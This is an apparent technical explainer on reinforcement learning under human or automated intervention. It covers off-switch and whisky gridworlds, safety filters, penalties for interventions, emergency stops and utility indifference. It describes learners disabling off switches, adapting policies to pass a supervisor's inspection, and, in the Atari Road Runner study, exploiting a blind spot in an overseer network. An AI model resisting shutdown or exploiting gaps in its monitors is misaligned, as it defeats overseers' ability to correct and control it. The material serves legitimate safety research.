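With a helper, a′ could be the action the policy would choose or the one the learner ends up taking. **Virtual policy value** uses the policy's choice. The matching algorithm, virtual Sarsa, is the same as Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa. It converges to the same values as Q-learning if the learner takes every action infinitely often and its policy gradually becomes greedy, always choosing the action with the highest estimate.

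**Empirical policy value** uses the action the learner ends up taking, as ordinary Sarsa does. Langlois and Everitt call this algorithm empirical Sarsa. It converges under the same conditions, but only if a solution exists, and sometimes none does. Suppose action 1 earns 2, action 2 loses 2, and both end the episode, while action 3 earns 1 and lets the learner choose again, with γ = 0.9. The helper turns action 3 into action 2 only if the policy always chooses action 3. As long as the policy sometimes chooses action 1, action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so the learner should always choose it. Once it does, action 3 is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and the learner should switch to action 1.

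### Testing for an incentive to get around the helper

A learner can get around a helper in two ways. It can move to states where the helper interferes less, for example by disabling an off switch. It can also change its policy so that the helper interferes less in the current state, for example by choosing actions that don't trigger a filter or by looking harmless to a supervisor who inspects it. A reason to do the first is called a state incentive, and a reason to do the second is called a policy incentive.

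Langlois and Everitt look for these incentives with an influence diagram, a chart in which arrows run from causes to effects. The policy and the state affect the action, which affects the reward and the next state. The helper's rule, P_A, has an arrow to every action, and also one to the policy, because training with a different helper may produce a different policy.

The test looks for two routes from the helper's rule to the same reward, one that goes through the policy and one that bypasses it. Without both routes, the learner has no reason to adapt to the helper. If both exist, the point where they meet shows which incentive is present:

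- **Policy incentive:** the routes meet before the one through the policy has reached a state. For example, rule → policy → action meets rule → action.
- **State incentive:** the routes meet at or after a state. For example, rule → policy → first action → next state → second action meets rule → second action.

Reward maximisation has both a policy incentive and a state incentive. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa have neither, because they evaluate every action as if it came straight from the policy, which removes the arrows from the helper's rule to the actions. Empirical Sarsa removes only the arrow to the current action, so it has a state incentive but no policy incentive. It may therefore avoid a supervised room, but it will not behave better inside it.

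The diagram has to show the problem that the algorithm solves, which may differ from what really happens. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the diagram with a separate variable for the action after any override. This shows that the learner can adapt to the helper's general rule but cannot see the result of a particular override before choosing its action.

Langlois and Everitt also tested a supervisor who checks a simulation of the policy before letting it act. Only the reward-maximising learner adapted its policy to pass the check.

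### The off switch and the whisky

They then trained all four algorithms on two small grid tasks from Leike and colleagues, 15 times each. One was the warehouse corridor with the off switch. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that, without an interruption, the short path returns 42 and the detour that disables the switch returns 38. On the short path, the learner gets stuck in half the episodes and then loses 1 point on each of the 100 steps, so its average return is (42 − 100)/2 = −29. Disabling the switch is therefore worth 67 points to a learner that takes interruptions into account and −4 points to one that ignores them.

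In the other task, the learner walks towards gold worth 50 and passes a flask of whisky on the way. Drinking it earns 5 but makes most of the learner's later actions random. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid and biased the random moves away from the gold. After drinking, 90% of actions are random, and only a tenth of those go right, towards the gold. A learner that tries to go right therefore goes right on 19% of its steps and left on 36%.

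| Algorithm | State incentive | Policy incentive | Disables the switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | no | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | no | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | yes | yes | no |

Designers want a learner that leaves the off switch alone and avoids the whisky, but each algorithm did only one of these. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa assume that they will carry out their own choices. This makes them indifferent to the off switch, but it also leads them to drink the whisky, because they expect to collect its 5 points and still reach the gold as planned. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies take the changed actions into account, so they avoid the whisky but also disable the switch.

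The result for virtual Sarsa was less stable than it appears in the table. In the warehouse, individual runs switched back and forth between the two routes. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate they used there. They chose a fixed rate because the shrinking rates that the theorem requires made learning extremely slow.

Leike and colleagues attributed the pattern to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. In their experiments, Rainbow drank the whisky when it used Q-learning updates and avoided it when it used Sarsa updates. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning. The number of steps in each update can also matter. Leike and colleagues had to limit Rainbow to one-step updates, because it quickly learned to avoid the whisky with three-step updates. Rewards over three steps partly reflect the actions the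 learner actually took, so a designer who uses longer updates to speed up training could also make the learner sensitive to interruptions.

### Recording an override as an action or as a consequence

Q-learning can learn the right behavior in both tasks if the designer records the two interventions differently. For an interruption, the program should store the action the learner ended up taking, as it did for Rainbow in the warehouse. After the whisky, it should store the action the learner proposed. The learner then has data in which it chose to go right but went left, so it learns that drinking makes the gold hard to reach.

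With the opposite choices, Q-learning would disable the switch and drink the whisky. Langlois and Everitt describe this as a choice between treating an intervention as a modified action and treating it as part of the transitions. An intervention can't be treated as part of the transitions when the supervisor inspects the whole policy. The choice doesn't arise for evolution strategies, because they learn from total rewards and don't use the recorded actions.

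The designer must also know what changed the action. If a robot's wheel turns left when the policy chose right, a supervisor or a broken motor could have caused it, and the program needs a signal to distinguish the two.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues compared ways of recording overrides on a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. They trained five algorithms ten times each with safety mechanisms that changed dangerous actions. Storing the proposed action and subtracting a penalty for each override gave the highest rewards and the fewest overrides. Storing the executed action helped when the mechanism chose the closest safe action but made results worse when it chose a safe action at random.

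A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), nevertheless advises training the critic, the part of an algorithm that estimates values, on the executed action. This advice conflicts less with Krasowski and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because they measured rewards with the safety mechanism switched on, which gives an advantage to a learner that accounts for the mechanism. The textbook's advice makes more sense for a designer who wants accurate values for the actions themselves.

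### Catching a falling robot

If the robot slips off the ledge and a person catches it and carries it to the goal, neither way of recording helps. The robot has already chosen the ledge by then, and none of its own actions could take it to the goal while it is falling. The catch is therefore part of the transitions, and the ledge is worth 10 under all four objectives. If the program recorded the catch as the robot's own action, the ledge would still be worth 10 under Q-learning, which would treat the catch as an action the robot could take every time it slipped.

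The record does matter if the helper works by remote control. Suppose a robot that slips can either grab a rail, which lets it reach the goal, or keep walking and fall. The helper always makes it grab the rail.

If the program stores the executed action, Q-learning learns a value of 10 for grabbing the rail. As long as the starting estimate for walking on is below 10, the robot learns to grab the rail itself and still earns 10 per trip after the helper leaves. If the program stores the proposed action, grabbing the rail and walking on both appear to be worth 10. If the robot then chooses to walk on, it earns only 1 per trip without the helper. Storing the executed action therefore teaches the robot something useful when it could have made the helper's correction itself.

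### Policy gradients and language models

Developers mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which don't choose actions by comparing action values. They sample actions from the policy and make an action more likely if it led to a better return than usual. For an action a in state s, the update is proportional to

(G − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

where G is the return that followed and b is a baseline, such as the average return. The last factor is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make a more likely.

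If a helper's overrides depend only on the state and the proposed action, and the program uses the proposed action in this formula, the helper is part of the environment. The average update then follows the gradient of the assisted return, so a policy-gradient learner has the same two incentives as evolution strategies, although it may stop at a local optimum. In the warehouse, going to the button leads to a return of 38 and the short path averages −29, so training makes the learner more likely to go to the button. This fits the result that A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to use the button.

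Markgraf and colleagues studied filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. They prove that for methods like A2C, whose critic estimates the value of states rather than actions, every update is identical whether the filter counts as part of the policy or part of the environment. Both versions use the probability of the proposed action. So although a designer can use this choice to control how Q-learning responds, it has no effect on these methods.

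The theory is less complete when the helper responds to the whole policy. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, with three levers that paid 1, 0 and −1. The helper tended to pull whichever levers the policy was least likely to choose. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst lever and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning always chose the best lever and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost equally between the best two levers and earned −0.54, less than the 0 it would have earned by choosing at random. Langlois and Everitt left a full explanation to future work. The formula above has no term for how a change in the policy changes the helper's response, which must be part of the reason.

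#### Leaving overridden steps out

One apparent solution is to skip the update for any step the helper controlled. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows that this happens automatically when a helper takes over completely in certain states. The learner's policy has no effect there, so those steps contribute nothing to the gradient.

This doesn't remove the state incentive. The warehouse learner decides whether to go to the button before anyone interrupts it, and the return for that decision still includes the 100 points it loses if it gets stuck. To ignore the interruption, the algorithm would also have to replace the return with an estimate of what it would have been without the interruption. Virtual Sarsa does something similar when it uses the policy's own choice as the next action.

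Skipping steps can also bias the update. *MRC-MMAgent* (2026), which trains language models to use tools, explains that a baseline adds no bias only because it doesn't depend on the sampled action. A rule that drops steps based on what the model did changes the average update.

Suppose the ledge robot proposes the road and the ledge equally often, and a helper turns it back to the road whenever it proposes the ledge. Every trip then earns 6. If the program learns from all the trips, the average update is zero for any baseline, because the updates from road proposals cancel those from ledge proposals. If it drops the trips that the helper changed, only the updates from road proposals remain. With a baseline of 0, these make the robot more likely to choose the road. With a baseline of 8, perhaps because the robot earns more on other tasks in the same batch, a reward of 6 is below the baseline,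 so the robot becomes more likely to choose the ledge.

A common interruption in language-model training is the length limit, which cuts off an answer before the model has finished. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) modifies GRPO so that a cut-off answer has no effect on the update if it is not incorrect and does not end in repetition. Because the program checks the answer before deciding whether to drop it, this changes the average update, which may well be useful but isn't the same as ignoring the interruption.

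A helper can keep the proposed and executed actions the same by removing forbidden actions before the learner chooses. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) cites a proof by Huang and Ontañón that policy gradients stay unbiased if the program does this before it turns the network's scores into probabilities. The paper also shows that when a learner has to find out by trial and error that an action doesn't work in some states, the network's shared features can make that action very unlikely in unvisited states where it is allowed.

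#### Tests with language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the grid tasks into text and gave them to four language models without further training. The text included the grid and the available actions, but no description of the goal or the rewards. All four models did well on the whisky task.

On the off-switch task, a version of Qwen3 that reasons before it acts scored 41 on the measure of safe behaviour, about the maximum. But the model had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect, so it walked straight into it and, when it got stuck, concluded that it had picked the object up. GPT-5-mini scored −18 on the same measure.

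Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with GRPO, but on four other grid tasks, so their experiments don't show whether GRPO teaches a model to disable the switch. In one of those tasks, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The models learned to take the shortcut and never found the safe route around it. Larger models, prompts that encouraged exploration, and a longer memory of past steps did not solve the problem.

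This makes it hard to predict how language models will behave in the off-switch task. GRPO reinforces pressing the button that disables the switch, but only if the model happens to try it during training. A model that never tries the button would look safe, even though the same training would favor disabling the switch once the model discovered how.

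## Why learners come to rely on a helper, and how reliance is reduced

An algorithm that takes overrides into account will learn to disable an off switch that lowers its return. It will also adapt to help that raises its return, and may then do badly once the helper leaves. This reliance has four separate causes. All four can operate while the reward signal is unchanged, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

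### Four causes

A helper can raise the return of a risky action. Suppose a robot can take a ledge or a road. A catcher under the ledge raises the ledge's value from 1 to 10, above the road's 6. The robot's estimates are correct while the catcher stays, so further training only strengthens its preference for the ledge. The helper causes this by changing the transitions, not the reward function.

A helper can also keep the learner out of states where it would have to act alone. Suppose the road has an icy bend and someone always carries the robot across it. The road is the best route with or without this help, so the help doesn't draw the robot towards danger. But the robot never practises on ice, and once the carrier leaves, its behaviour there is whatever its network happens to produce. Leaving the reward unchanged doesn't prevent this, because the robot still has no experience on ice.

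The same gap in experience is partly why help speeds up learning. In one task from Oh and colleagues, a simulated car earns more reward by driving fast along a circle inside a walled area. Training converged much faster with their most reliable filter, probably because it removed the attempts that would have ended at the wall.

Even in states the learner visits often, its estimates of danger can be wrong or missing. In the earlier cliff example, the helper blocks every step off the edge, so stepping off looks harmless if the learner's proposed action is the one recorded. Gadipudi and colleagues give this kind of error as one reason their robots, trained with a filter, collided in nearly every episode without it.

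If the program records the executed action, it has no data about stepping off. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, whenever the filter acts, a policy trained to choose the action with the highest estimated value is relying on estimates for actions that never appeared in the training data. Both ways of recording actions leave the reward signal intact, but they cause different problems for the designer.

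Finally, states near the helper become worth seeking. Suppose nobody guards the nearest ledge, but a catcher stands under an identical one further away, and walking there gives a reward of −2. A trip by the guarded ledge nets 8, so the robot makes the walk. If it keeps doing so after the catcher leaves, it earns −1 per trip. Here too, the helper can cause reliance without changing the reward.

### A human overseer on Atari

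*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an early test of what happens when a person prevents every disaster during training. An overseer watched learners play three Atari games and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. The researchers defined the catastrophes as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the learner's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. The overseer also gave the learner a penalty for each catastrophic action, which changed its reward.

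After about four hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained on the overseer's decisions, took over. It supervised the learner for another 12 to 24 hours and was meant to stay in place permanently. In Pong and Space Invaders, the learner played well without catastrophes, whereas learners without oversight had more than ten thousand in each game. In Road Runner, the Blocker reduced deaths from 50 to 1 per ten thousand frames.

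The learner still depended on the Blocker. In Pong it kept attempting catastrophic actions in about one episode in 80, although the penalty was larger than any reward it could gain afterward. Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. A learner that stops trying an action also stops receiving the penalty for it, and later updates to its network can undo what it learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten.

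With learning switched off, the rate of attempted catastrophes fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per episode, and it fell to zero when the learner also always took its most likely action. Freezing the policy before the helper leaves therefore removes this problem, as long as the designer doesn't freeze it at a bad moment. Another Pong learner, which started with the same human protection and then continued with only the penalties, kept causing occasional catastrophes.

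In Road Runner, the learner exploited a weakness in the helper. A learner that dies at the right moment can replay part of the first level, where it scores more than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented these deaths for 16 million frames. Then the learner learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to detect that it was about to die. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

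A helper that works with one policy can therefore fail with the policy the learner has later. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar problem with a safety margin chosen to allow for errors in a model. At the same setting, the margin was wide enough from 0.3% to 95% of the time, depending on the trained policy.

Human time was the other obstacle. In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the Blocker needed 120 examples of attempted catastrophes, and one observation in 166 was such an example:

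0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

Once the learner had improved, only about one observation in 100,000 was an attempted catastrophe, so collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. An overseer should therefore gather examples early, while the learner still makes many mistakes.

### Taking a safety filter away

A program that filters actions takes no human time, and researchers can easily switch it off to see what the learner has learned. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) did this with a simulated drone. The drone had to fly a figure of eight and earned up to 1 point per step, or 250 in total, for staying close to the path. The filter kept it within limits on position, speed and tilt. The position limits were slightly tighter than the path, so following the path exactly would have broken them.

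The filter corrected unsafe actions during training, and every episode started in a state from which the filter could keep the drone safe. The learner also paid a charge proportional to the squared size of each correction, with a weight α. These are the average returns over five training runs for each weight, leaving out the charge:

| Weight α | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
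|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the two smaller penalties, the drone could barely follow the path without the filter. With a penalty weight of 10, removing the filter did not change the drone's average return, although individual results varied far more. But the return measures only how closely the drone follows the path. Without the filter, every policy broke the safety limits, though less often when the penalty was larger. A test without the helper therefore has to measure safety as well as return.

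The mismatch also arises when a filter is added only after training. Drones that trained with neither a filter nor a penalty earned 222 on their own but only 200 when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues added the filter afterwards. *Turning Safety into Competence* reported a similar result in a game where two four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a field. Policies that trained with a filter and kept it won 76.5% of their games. Adding the same filter to policies from four other training methods raised the share of their games without safety violations by up to 22 percentage points, but it changed their win rates by at most 7 points, to between 40% and 54%.

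In a version with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter lowered the win rates of three of those four methods, in one case from 68% to 46%. The paper explains that these policies had never learned to work with the filter, so they kept proposing unsafe actions and the filter kept interrupting them.

Keeping the filter permanently avoids this mismatch, but the policy remains dependent on it. *FAITH* (2026) keeps the filter and adds no safety term to the task reward, because the policy can adapt to the filter's corrections during training.

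Training without any filter also has problems. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shield, a program that removes overly risky actions before the learner chooses. In a task with lava, a learner without the shield reached a reasonable return but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. In a task where an adversary chases the learner, the unshielded learner never found a good way to avoid capture.

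### Charging for each intervention

If a helper acts only when something triggers it, a policy that never triggers it earns the same return after the helper is removed. Designers can therefore reduce reliance by penalizing the learner each time the helper intervenes. With this penalty, the helper no longer leaves the learner's reward unchanged, and the size of the penalty matters.

In theory, the penalty for corrections should not have lowered the drone's return. Whenever the filter would correct an action, the learner can propose the corrected action itself and get the same result without the penalty. Any positive penalty weight should therefore be enough for a learner that finds the best policy. In practice, weights of 0.1 and 1 were too weak, and a weight of 100 reduced the return with the filter by about 5% compared with a weight of 1.

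The robot cannot catch itself on the ledge, so a penalty for each catch there changes what each route is worth. As with the burden on the helper, the penalty must exceed about 13.3 per catch before the road is the better choice.

If the charge is above 30, a catch leaves the robot with less than the −20 it would get from a fall. If the road is closed and the robot has to choose between a guarded ledge and an unguarded one, it will take the unguarded one, because it has learned from the charge to avoid the helper.

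A large charge can also make the robot avoid a risk worth taking. Suppose the robot slips only one time in ten on a drier ledge. Without help, that ledge is worth 7, which is better than the road. With a catcher and a charge of 50 per catch, the ledge is worth only 5, so the robot wrongly takes the road. A charge equal to the catch's value, here 30, avoids all these errors, but someone has to know that value.

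A penalty also works only if the helper detects the behavior it penalizes. In Road Runner, the Blocker failed to detect that behavior in one corner of the screen, so the learner avoided both the block and the penalty.

#### Treating an intervention as the end

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) combines a penalty for each intervention with a rule for when to intervene. The helper has a cautious backup policy, such as braking. When the learner proposes an action, the helper estimates how much the risk of failure would increase if the backup policy took over after that action instead of immediately. If this increase, called an advantage, is above a threshold η, the backup policy takes over immediately. In the learner's data, the episode ends at that point with a reward of −1.

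The learner gets no feedback on what happens after the helper takes over, so a rescue can't make a risky action look good. Suppose the backup policy takes the road, which carries no risk, and the threshold for blocking an action is 5%. The ledge carries a 30% risk, so the helper blocks it. The learner gets 6 for the road and −1 for the ledge, and it takes the road whether or not the helper is there.

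The drier ledge shows the cost. Its risk is 10%, which is still above the threshold, so the helper blocks it too. If the designer would have accepted that risk, the robot loses 1 per trip by taking the road. Wagener and colleagues prove a general limit on this loss for tasks where every reward is between 0 and 1. Without the helper, the learned policy's return falls short of the best policy's by at most

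2P / (1 − γ) + ε

Here P is the probability that the helper would override the best policy at some point, with later steps discounted, and ε is how far the learner's return falls short of the best possible return in the modified task. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0, the loss is at most 2 if P is 0.01. If P is 0.5, the limit rises to 100, which guarantees nothing because no policy can earn more than 100.

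They also limit the risk of failure after the helper leaves. If the helper never underestimates risks, the learned policy's risk is at most the estimated risk of the backup policy plus η/(1 − γ) + ε. With γ = 0.99, even a threshold η of 0.001 can add 10 percentage points, so the guarantee is useful only when interventions are very strict.

In practice, the helper must allow at least one other action in every state where it would block one. Otherwise, the learner can reach a state where it can't avoid the penalty, and the rewards it earns on the way may outweigh it.

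Wagener and colleagues tested this with a simulated running robot that had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. One helper used a simple rule based on the predicted height after the next action. It prevented every violation during training, but the learned policy was consistently unsafe without it. A helper that planned several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe on their own. The researchers think the simple rule probably left the robot in states with no allowed action, a problem that did not show up as violations during training.

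The closest earlier method, curriculum induction (Turchetta and colleagues, 2020), also trained the learner in a modified task that discouraged interventions. Wagener and colleagues note that the method included no procedure for constructing the interventions and no performance guarantee.

### Learning from emergency stops

The simplest kind of supervision is a stop button. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies learners that never see the task's reward. Their only reward is −1 when a supervisor stops them and 0 otherwise.

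Training a learner only to minimise how often a supervisor stops it works if the supervisor stops every action that an expert would not take, because only the expert's policy then avoids all stops. It fails when the supervisor stops only the worst mistakes. In one test, a supervisor stopped a simulated moon lander when it descended too fast near the ground. An existing method of this kind taught the lander to stay away from the ground, so it avoided being stopped but did not learn to land.

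Pronovost and colleagues add a prior policy, meaning one that already has some knowledge of the task, for instance from imitating people. At each step, the learner maximises

−(probability of a stop) − ω × (distance from the prior policy)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. When the weight ω is close to zero, the learner first avoids stops and then uses the prior to choose among the remaining policies.

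Suppose the ledge robot's prior takes the road 60% of the time, takes the ledge 30% of the time and stands still 10% of the time. A supervisor stops the robot whenever it heads for the ledge. Taking the road and standing still both avoid a stop, so under the older method, which favours randomness among equally good actions, the robot does each half the time. With the prior and a small ω, it keeps the prior's six-to-one ratio between them and takes the road 86% of the time. This preference for the road comes entirely from the prior, because the stops give the robot no information about whether the road is better than standing still.

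This method provably never makes stops more frequent than they were under the prior, whereas the older method can if its preference for randomness is too strong. In simulations of the lander and two walking or running robots, the new method did better with many supervisors, and its advantage was largest when stops carried little information and the prior was good. It also worked with supervisors who reacted late, while the older method got worse. Changing ω by a factor of ten made little difference.

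The prior has to contain information that the stops do not. The researchers built one prior by training a policy only to avoid stops, and this policy happened to succeed at the task almost half the time. Their method then produced no meaningful improvement. All the supervisors were programs, so it is still unknown how well the method works with people, who may be less consistent about when they press the button.

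### Teaching the learner what the helper knows

Penalties make risky actions and places near the helper less appealing, but they don't give the learner practice in states it never reaches. A learner that was penalized for every correction can still make a small error after the filter is removed and end up in an unfamiliar state.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) combine a filter with an extra reward that depends on how safe the proposed action was, so the learner gets feedback on its proposal even when the filter changes the action. They trained a humanoid robot this way in simulation, and the real robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter.

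Gadipudi and colleagues compared CBF-RL with their own method on simulated robots, always testing without the filter. With one robot, CBF-RL led to collisions in at most 4% of episodes. With three robots and four obstacles, it led to collisions in 5% to 67% of episodes, depending on how the robots moved and how much they could see, and few robots reached their goals.

Their own method deals with the missing experience. The learner estimates values only for actions that the filter let through, which avoids overvaluing unsafe proposals. The program also generates states where robots are about to collide, computes the filter's action in each, and trains the policy to imitate those actions. No robot has to enter these states, so training stays free of collisions. When each robot could sense only its surroundings, there were no collisions in 1,800 test episodes, but about 5% to 7% of the robots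 did not reach their goals in the scene with three robots and four obstacles. When the robots could see the whole scene, the same method led to collisions in 7% to 8% of episodes with that layout.

The filter limits the speed at which a robot approaches an obstacle's safety margin to α times the remaining distance. If the trained policy never exceeds this limit by more than ν, the robot is guaranteed never to cross the margin by more than ν/α, however long it runs. For example, with α = 2 per second and ν = 0.1 metres per second, the robot goes at most 5 centimetres past the margin. If the margin is wider than that, the robot can't hit the obstacle. The proof covers robots that directly control their velocity.

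This method adds no penalty for corrections, but it gives the learner a second objective, imitating the filter. The filter must also give a good answer in any invented state, which is much easier for a program with a model of the robots than for a person watching a screen. The average imitation error gives a limit on the probability of a collision only if the invented states cover the situations that the robots meet on their own.

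## Compensating the learner so that it neither seeks nor avoids intervention

A penalty for each rescue works best when it equals the value the learner gains from the rescue, because the learner then gains nothing by seeking or avoiding the helper. This idea is older than the experiments with penalties. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign that it had turned against people. An AI with its own goals would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted to remove this motive by making the AI indifferent to the intervention.

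The method is to add a compensatory reward at the moment of the intervention:

C = (expected return without the intervention) − (expected return with it)

The learner's expected total is then the same with or without the intervention. A shutdown usually reduces the learner's expected reward, so C is positive and is added to the reward. For example, the warehouse robot that people shut down in the rain loses the reward of 1 for carrying in a box. If it receives 1 for each shutdown, a trip outside is worth 1 in any weather, and the robot prefers going outside to sorting boxes for 0.6. A rescue leaves the learner better off, so C is negative and is deducted from the learner's reward.

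### What the ledge robot should pay

When the helper catches the ledge robot, the trip ends with 10 instead of −20. The compensatory reward is therefore −20 − 10 = −30. A caught trip now totals −20, the same as a fall, and the ledge is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 30) = 1

This is what the ledge is worth without the helper. The robot takes the road, which is worth 6, and that is still the right choice after the helper leaves.

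A charge smaller than 30 would also keep the robot on the road, as long as it exceeds about 13.3. To set the charge at 30, the helper needs to know how bad the fall would have been, but not how often the robot slips or what the other routes are worth. To calculate the 13.3 threshold, the helper needs to know the chance of a slip and the value of the road, and it must already know that the road is the right choice, a decision that the exact charge of 30 leaves to the robot.

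The charge doesn't have to be very accurate here. On the drier ledge, where the robot slips one time in ten and should take the risk, any charge below 40 leads it to the right choice. Any charge between 13.3 and 40 therefore works for both ledges.

Other tasks leave less room for error. In the warehouse corridor with the off switch, the short path returns 42, the detour that disables the switch returns 38, and getting stuck returns −100. The exact compensation for getting stuck is 142. The learner still takes the detour if the compensation is below 134, and it gets more reward from being stuck than from reaching the goal if the compensation is above 142. The designer would therefore have to know the returns to within about 6%.

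Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the formula must use expectations from the learner's own model of the world, even where that model is wrong. Suppose the ledge robot believes that a fall is worth −5. With a charge of 30 for each catch, it expects −20 when the helper catches it and −5 when nobody does, so it tries to avoid the helper. A charge of 15 would make this robot indifferent.

### Three aims and a robot behind a bar

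Armstrong and O'Rourke turned the idea into a family of methods with three aims. The first is to make the reward depend on some event without giving the learner a motive to manipulate that event. The second, which they call effective disbelief, is to make the learner act as if some event could never happen. The third, which they call a seamless transition, is to switch the learner from one reward function to another without the learner preparing for the switch.

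The concert robot illustrates all three. It gives everyone a wristband at the door because it later earns a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone wearing a wristband. It can also ask for ID, but this reduces its reward by 1.

#### Rewards that depend on an event

One remedy is to replace the wristband in the reward function with something the robot can't influence. The designer picks a default policy, such as always asking for ID, and rewards the robot for serving people who would have had a wristband under that policy. The robot only has to estimate whether a customer would have had one, which depends on the customer's age. It never has to follow the default policy, which would earn a poor average reward of −1 per customer.

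The robot now gains nothing at the bar by giving a wristband to someone who looks too young, and its expected penalty from the random human checks rises from 1/300 to 2/300 if it does. It therefore gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

However, this robot now ignores the wristbands. It would serve someone without a wristband if it believed that person was an adult. People who want to control the robot through the wristbands need a different construction.

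Armstrong and O'Rourke's alternative bases the robot's reward only on the 1% of customers whom humans check at random. The robot earns 1 for serving a checked customer with valid ID and loses 1 for serving a checked customer without it. At the bar, the checked customers with wristbands are the ones who have valid ID, so the robot does best by serving only customers with wristbands. It has no reason to hand out extra wristbands at the door, because they don't change who gets checked or who has ID.

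This method weakens the reward signal. Only one customer in 200 is an adult whom a human has checked, so the robot rarely earns anything for a drink. This doesn't affect Armstrong and O'Rourke's robot, which already has a model of its world, but it would slow down a robot that had to learn by trial and error.

#### Acting as if an event could never happen

Someone who is certain that a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will someone who thinks the coin is fair but whose winnings are the same whatever they bet whenever it lands heads, because the bet then matters only if the coin lands tails. Effective disbelief uses this equivalence. If the learner always receives a constant c when event Z happens, its expected return is

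c × P(Z) + (1 − P(Z)) × (expected return if Z does not happen)

As long as the learner can't affect P(Z), the best policy is the one that is best when Z does not happen.

For the concert robot, Z is "no human checks this customer". The robot then behaves as if humans checked everyone. Under that assumption, giving everyone a wristband earns 0 on average, because the penalties for minors cancel the reward from drinks sold to adults. Giving wristbands only to people who look old enough earns about 0.17.

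The same method can make the ledge robot ignore its helper. Suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the helper is present that day, and the robot receives a constant c for every trip on days when the helper is present. The road is then worth c/2 + 3 and the ledge c/2 + 0.5, so the robot takes the road whatever c is.

But the designer has to tie the constant to the helper's presence, not to the catch, because the robot can affect the chance of a catch by choosing the ledge. If each caught trip earned a constant c, the ledge would be worth 7 + 0.3c, which is more than the road whenever c is above about −3.3, so even a constant of 0 would send the robot onto the ledge. Tying the constant to the helper's presence also has a drawback, since a robot that has to learn from experience finds out about the ledge only on days when nobody is there to catch it.

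A designer could instead make the learner believe that the event has zero probability. *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, an early post on the subject, argues against this. An advanced AI could work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and why. It would also still prefer one outcome to the other, so it might try to change its beliefs back.

#### Switching from one reward to another

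The concert robot's designer might want it to care only about correct wristbands at the door and only about drinks at the bar. A robot that foresees the switch will use its time at the door to prepare for the bar. The compensatory reward, given at the moment of the switch, removes this motive by subtracting everything the robot expects to earn at the bar and adding what it would have earned by continuing its first job.

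| Average per customer | Wristbands for everyone | Only for people who look old enough |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties at the door | −0.005 | −0.003 |
| Earnings at the bar | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| Total without compensation | 0.99 | 0.497 |
| Total with compensation | −0.005 | −0.003 |

With compensation, the robot does better by judging ages as accurately as it can. By the time it reaches the bar, the subtraction has already happened, and the robot still earns 1 for each drink it serves correctly.

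Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that the arrangement is not stable, because the learner expects neither to gain nor to lose by deleting the compensatory reward. They suggest letting the learner keep a small share of what it expects from the second job. In this example, the share has to stay below about 0.3%, or the robot goes back to giving everyone a wristband.

The same correction turns ordinary Sarsa into the version that ignores interruptions, while Q-learning needs no correction. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and a helper forces an action with an estimate of 2 when the learner would have chosen one with an estimate of 10. The correction is 0.1 × 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 0.72. This raises the new estimate in the earlier Sarsa example from 4.58 to 5.3, which is what it would have been without the helper.

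### Where indifference falls short

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible AI system as one that cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. Indifference is weaker than corrigibility, since an indifferent learner doesn't resist correction but has no reason to assist it either.

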